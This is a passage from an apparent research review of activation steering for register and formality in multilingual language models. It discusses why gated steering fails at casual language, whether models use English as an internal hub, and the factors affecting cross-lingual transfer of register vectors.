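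Gurgurov and colleagues also report that their combined vectors and gates worked in six languages they hadn't used to build them: Chinese, Portuguese, Hindi, French, Norwegian and Czech. That conclusion is about the behaviours in general. The gates mostly failed at casual language even in the nine main languages, so the conclusion is not evidence that they can produce casual Hindi or Czech.

### Why the gates might fail at casual language

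Gurgurov and colleagues don't discuss this failure when they explain why gates work. The problem must lie in the steering strength, because the gates use the same vector as constant-strength steering, which scored 76.8 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.1 for the gate.

The training is one possible cause. While a gate trains, the model processes a finished casual answer, so the earlier text is already casual and a weak push may be enough. When the model writes its own answer, it starts without any casual text and may need a much stronger push. The gates for language had the same disadvantage but still averaged about 93, compared with 82.5 for constant strength. However, a model that stays in English gets almost every word of a German answer wrong, which adds a lot to the prediction error. Using the wrong register adds little, because a casual answer shares most of its words with a formal one,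 so training does little to strengthen the register gate's push.

The penalty could make this worse. It pulled all the single gates in the Gemma models towards a strength of 10, while the search for a constant coefficient covered values up to 16. If informal language needs unusually strong steering, a target of 10 was too low. The joint gates had no such penalty, but they started from the single gates, which did.

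The scores for Gemma 2 9B are also evidence that the language of the training answers matters. Its joint gates scored 62.9 in English and at most 13.6 in any other language. If the casual training answers were mostly in English, the gates may have learned to steer only English text. But Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit this pattern, since its joint gates scored 17.7 in English and 40.9 in German.

The informal gate's strengths would help decide between these explanations. If they stay near zero from the first word of an answer, the gate never starts the change of register, and a constant push for the first few tokens might fix the problem. If the strengths are as large as the constant coefficient and the text is still formal, the cause must be where the gate pushes or in which direction.

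## What decides whether a register vector transfers

Kialy and colleagues built their vector from English, Hebrew and Russian slang, but it shifted formality in Gemma's Japanese output about as strongly as in its English output. The usual explanation is that the middle layers of a multilingual model represent a text's content in a form partly shared across languages, and later layers turn that content into the words of one language. A vector added in the middle layers would then change this shared representation, and the later layers would express the change in Japanese or Thai. Most of the evidence for this explanation concerns topics, facts and grammar, so it supports the explanation for register only indirectly.

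### What the languages share

If the explanation is right, a model should encode the output language mainly in its later layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of making a model answer in one of 32 languages, found that most of the language-specific structure in Llama 3.1 8B was in roughly the upper half of the model's 32 layers. It also found that the directions for related languages lay close together.

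Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, separate language from content by averaging. They run a model on translations of the same sentences and compute the mean activation v_l for each language l. Because the sentences all have the same content, they treat the average of these means as the content, c, and the remainder as the language:

r_l = v_l − c

Adding r_l for German makes answers in German more likely, and the answers stay largely accurate. Language and content therefore seem to be at least roughly additive, which helps register steering, since the aim is to change the register without changing the language.

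Factual recall shows a similar pattern. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) mixed a model's activations for "The capital of Canada is" with those for the same phrase in Dutch, in varying proportions. The mixture changed the language of the answer but had little effect on whether it was correct.

The most detailed evidence concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They also trained probes to recognise categories such as plural, past tense and feminine gender in each language, and ranked the autoencoders' features by their effect on each probe. Up to half of the top 32 features for a category were the same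 across languages. One feature ranked highly in all 15 of the studied languages that mark grammatical gender.

They then switched off every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages. The Llama 3 probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to guessing. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. In a translation test, changing one shared feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, for example, but similar changes often failed for some other categories.

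Slang features overlap less. Kialy and colleagues' counts for layer 20 imply that any two of their languages share between 15 and 24 of their top 100 features, or 8% to 14% of all the features on the two lists. The two studies ranked features differently, so the comparison is only rough. A difference is still plausible, because many languages mark plurals in comparable ways but each has its own slang.

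### A neutral representation or an English one

A shared representation could still be closer to one language than to others. In 2024, Wendler and others asked whether Llama models work in English internally. Brinkmann and colleagues, who include Wendler, summarise the finding as a concept space closer to English than to other languages, but Schut and colleagues cite the study as evidence for a language-neutral space.

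Two explanations of the register results remain. The model may represent casual talk in a way that belongs to no particular language, or it may use English as a hub, in which case the vector acts through the model's link between casual Thai and casual English.

Schut and colleagues argue that multilingual models use English as a hub. They used the logit lens, which passes the residual stream at each layer through the output matrix to show which word scores highest there. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" scored highest at earlier layers before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* did not appear in English first.

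They repeated this for 720 generated sentences per model and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared on the way. In Mandarin, where shared spellings with English cannot inflate the count, the share was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which has the most multilingual training data of the four. Kialy and colleagues steered a smaller Gemma model, so English may play a larger part in their results than it would in a model like Aya.

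In the same study, Schut and colleagues also tested steering with vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", which they derived from example sentences in five languages. They counted a steered sentence as a success if it was coherent and contained the word. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

This is good evidence of an English hub for topic words, but register also depends on contractions, missing subjects and verb endings, which are closer to the grammatical words that showed no detour through English. English vectors might also work best simply because the models represent English text more precisely. For figurative language, though, vectors from Bengali transferred best in the smaller Qwen model that Liu and colleagues tested.

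### English words and switches to English

The slang features in Gemma mostly promote English words, which could happen whether the model works through English internally or uses a language-neutral representation. In the first case, a slang feature should promote "dude" in any language, and later layers should replace it with a local equivalent. In the second, the English words may reflect only the output matrix's bias towards English, which is how Kialy and colleagues explain them.

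The switches to English during steering are harder to reconcile with a strictly neutral representation, which should not favour any language. An English hub explains why the switches went mostly to English and why they were more common under informal steering, because adding the vector strengthens casual English words and subtracting it weakens them. But a neutral representation could have the same effect if the model has learned that casual text is usually English.

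The vector may contribute little to some of the language switches. Models sometimes answer in the wrong language without any steering. Sterz and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o was asked, in another language, to write in Portuguese, and only 88% of its lines were in Portuguese. Llama 3.1 70B also leaned towards English when Schut and colleagues mixed its activations for German and English facts without steering it towards casual language. Reporting the switching rate at α = 0 would show how much the register vector adds.

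The overlap between feature lists is evidence against English being a hub that links slang across languages. If it were, Hebrew and Russian should each share more slang features with English than with each other. At layer 20, Hebrew and Russian share 24 features with each other, while Russian shares 21 with English and Hebrew shares 15 with English. The order is the same at layer 9. But this evidence is weak because the Hebrew and Russian word lists are short and overlap in meaning.

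Two experiments that the register studies did not try would separate the readings better. One is to apply the logit lens while the steered model writes Thai. Casual English words in the middle layers, just before the Thai slang, would favour the hub reading. The other is to calculate r_l for English, remove the part of the register vector that lies along it, and steer with what remains. If the Thai still became more casual and the model stopped switching to English, the vector would not need English.

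### Related languages

If related languages share more of the model's internal representations, a register vector should transfer best within a language family. The evidence for this comes mainly from probes.

For *TenseLoC* (2025), Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues wrote past, present and future versions of sentences in eight languages and trained probes to tell the tenses apart in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes transferred best between languages of the same family, such as Italian and Spanish, and most transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai. The Thai result is unsurprising because Thai verbs don't change with tense, and speakers use separate words to indicate time.

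One study tested tense steering in only one new language, German, using features found in English. The model had to fill a gap with one of three verb forms while the features for the correct tense were strengthened. In German, accuracy rose from 60% to as much as 72% for the present and from 63% to 68% for the past, but fell from 44% to 36% for the future at the strongest setting. Transfer therefore partly failed even though the two languages are closely related.

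Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect that German word order caused the poor results for the future tense. The choice of features may also have contributed, because the set for the future included every feature from the sets for the past and present. The task is another possible cause, since Germans often use the present tense for future events, as in "Morgen komme ich" ("I'm coming tomorrow"), and the test counted such answers as wrong.

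*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compared probes and steering across 17 languages, using directions for grammatical preference. Over all 272 ordered pairs of languages, probe accuracy fell as the grammatical distance between the languages grew (r = −0.66), but the effect of steering did not follow distance. Four of the probes did no better than chance in their own language, which makes part of the probe result hard to interpret. The difference may arise because a probe's boundary between two classes has to be in the right place, while steering only has to shift activations in roughly the right direction.

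The register results look more like the steering results than the probe results, since the vector worked no better in German than in Japanese. By contrast, the output-language vectors in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) carried over to related languages, as one would expect of vectors that encode what distinguishes a language.

How similarly a model represents two languages may predict transfer better than whether they belong to the same language family. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), a trained vector transferred better between languages that the model represented similarly. Researchers could calculate this similarity for the nine languages in the Gemma experiment and compare it with the size of the formality shift.

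### Other conditions that might matter

For most of the other likely conditions, the evidence comes from properties other than register.

| Condition | Evidence on register | Evidence on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Two layers compared, but only in the source languages | Output language |
| Competence in the target language | Inferred | Output language and figurative language |
| Number and variety of source languages | Indirect comparisons only | Sentiment and figurative language |
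| Text used to train the autoencoder | None | Output language and tense |
| The model's default formality | Inferred | None |
| Word choice or obligatory grammar | Inferred | Number, gender and tense |

### Layer

Kialy and colleagues compared layers 9 and 20 of Gemma's 42 layers in English, Hebrew and Russian. They also looked at layer 31 but dropped it because too few of its features were active on the slang words. They attribute this to the last layers dealing mainly with predicting the next token, which fits the idea that late layers are poor places to look for a shared representation.

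The next step is to steer the six held-out languages at layer 9. If later layers determine the output language, steering at layer 9 should cause fewer switches to English than equally effective steering at layer 20, because more layers remain to correct the language.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a way to choose the layer in advance, but for steering the output language. It calculates one vector per language at each layer and correlates the vectors with each other. From the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, it then calculates the share of the variation that lies along a single direction:

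f = λ_max / Σλ

The value of f would be 1 if the vectors for all 21 languages pointed the same way, and about 0.05 if they were unrelated. The method selects layers where f is close to 0.5 to balance shared and language-specific structure. In Gemma 2 9B these are layers 14 and 23, which also gave the best results in steering tests.

Layer 20, where the register vector worked, lies between them. But layers with a higher f may suit register better, because a register vector should change what the languages share without changing the language.

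### Competence in the target language

A register vector should transfer less well to a language the model knows poorly. Georgian had the weakest response in the Gemma experiment, which would fit if Gemma knows Georgian poorly, but nobody measured how well it writes casual Georgian without steering.

In *CLaS-Bench*, a vector transferred poorly even to a language the model could write. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in Georgian with a difference-of-means vector scored 32.9 out of 100, compared with an average of 84.5 across languages. An English instruction to answer in Georgian scored 80.3, so the model could write relevant Georgian and the vector failed for some other reason. In Tibetan, steering scored 8.5 and the better of two prompts only 38.2, which suggests that the model knows little Tibetan.

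Register studies could make the same comparison by prompting the model for casual text in each language. If prompting works and steering doesn't, the problem is probably the vector. If both fail, the cause is more likely the model's competence or the judge.

### Number and variety of source languages

More source languages should help average out what is peculiar to each, but for sentiment a single language may be enough. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment directions from single languages with a multilingual one. In Gemma 3, their cosine similarities were between 0.982 and 0.997. The lowest figure for Javanese was 0.937, in Qwen 3. Some similarity is inevitable if the multilingual direction includes each language's data, but an average of five unrelated directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.45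 with each.

The vector's source language can still matter. Liu and colleagues found that, for figurative language, different source languages could produce quite different gains in the same target language.

Register vectors derived from English alone worked in Finnish, Japanese and Korean, so several source languages are not necessary. Whether they help is less clear. Kialy and colleagues selected features differently for their two-language and three-language vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of languages. A cleaner test would build vectors from one, two and three languages, using the same total number of examples for each, and apply them to the same held-out languages.

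### The text used to train the autoencoder

An autoencoder trained on English may lack features for other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* tested this by comparing autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with others trained the same way on Wikipedia in 21 languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries. The gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller.

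The advantage may be smaller for register. Controlling the output language requires features that distinguish languages, which an autoencoder trained on English is unlikely to learn. Register transfer requires features that languages share. The autoencoders that Brinkmann and colleagues used were trained mostly on English text but still contained grammatical features common to many languages.

In the tense study, Tumurchuluun and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the reconstruction from Llama Scope, an openly available set of autoencoders trained mainly on English. Even without steering, this cut accuracy on English past-tense questions from 81% to 13%, while their own multilingual autoencoder left it at 81%. Because accuracy fell even in English, the likely cause is poor reconstruction rather than too little training on other languages. Kialy and colleagues avoided this problem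 by adding decoder vectors to the original residual stream instead of replacing it with a reconstruction.

Transfer also doesn't require an autoencoder, since a difference-of-means vector from English text carried over to other languages in the same Gemma model. A multilingual autoencoder might still find informal features that an English one misses. Repeating the Gemma experiment with both autoencoders would show whether those features steer better.

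### The model's default formality

Steering toward informality can change the output less in a language where the model already writes casually. Suppose unsteered text scores 0.7 for formality in one language and 0.3 in another, and the most casual text the model can write scores 0.1 in both. Steering can then lower the score by at most 0.6 in the first language and 0.2 in the second, even if the vector works equally well in both.

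This could distort comparisons between languages, but no register study has tested how much. Gemma's unsteered English and German differed only slightly in formality.

Kialy and colleagues note that training models to be assistants favours standard, edited text, which probably makes their default style more formal. Applying the same vector to Gemma 2 9B before and after this training would show whether the default style affects transfer.

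### Word choice and obligatory grammar

Japanese verbs have plain and polite endings. English has no equivalent, so English examples can't include this contrast. A vector built from them could change Japanese endings only if the model connects those endings to a broader representation of casual talk.

The grammatical features that many languages share make it conceivable that a model could link English slang to a Japanese verb ending, but they are not evidence that it does. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that represent the same category in several languages, such as plural in English and German, whereas slang and a verb ending are different kinds of expression. An English hub probably wouldn't help either, since few grammatical words passed through English in the Llama and Aya models that Schut and colleagues studied.

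The formality scores for steered Japanese don't settle the question, because casual words could lower them even if every sentence still ended politely. Researchers could count the polite verb endings directly. They could also derive a vector from Japanese sentences that differ only in their verb endings and apply it while the model writes English. If the English then contained more contractions and slang, that would mean the model connects grammatical politeness with casual vocabulary.
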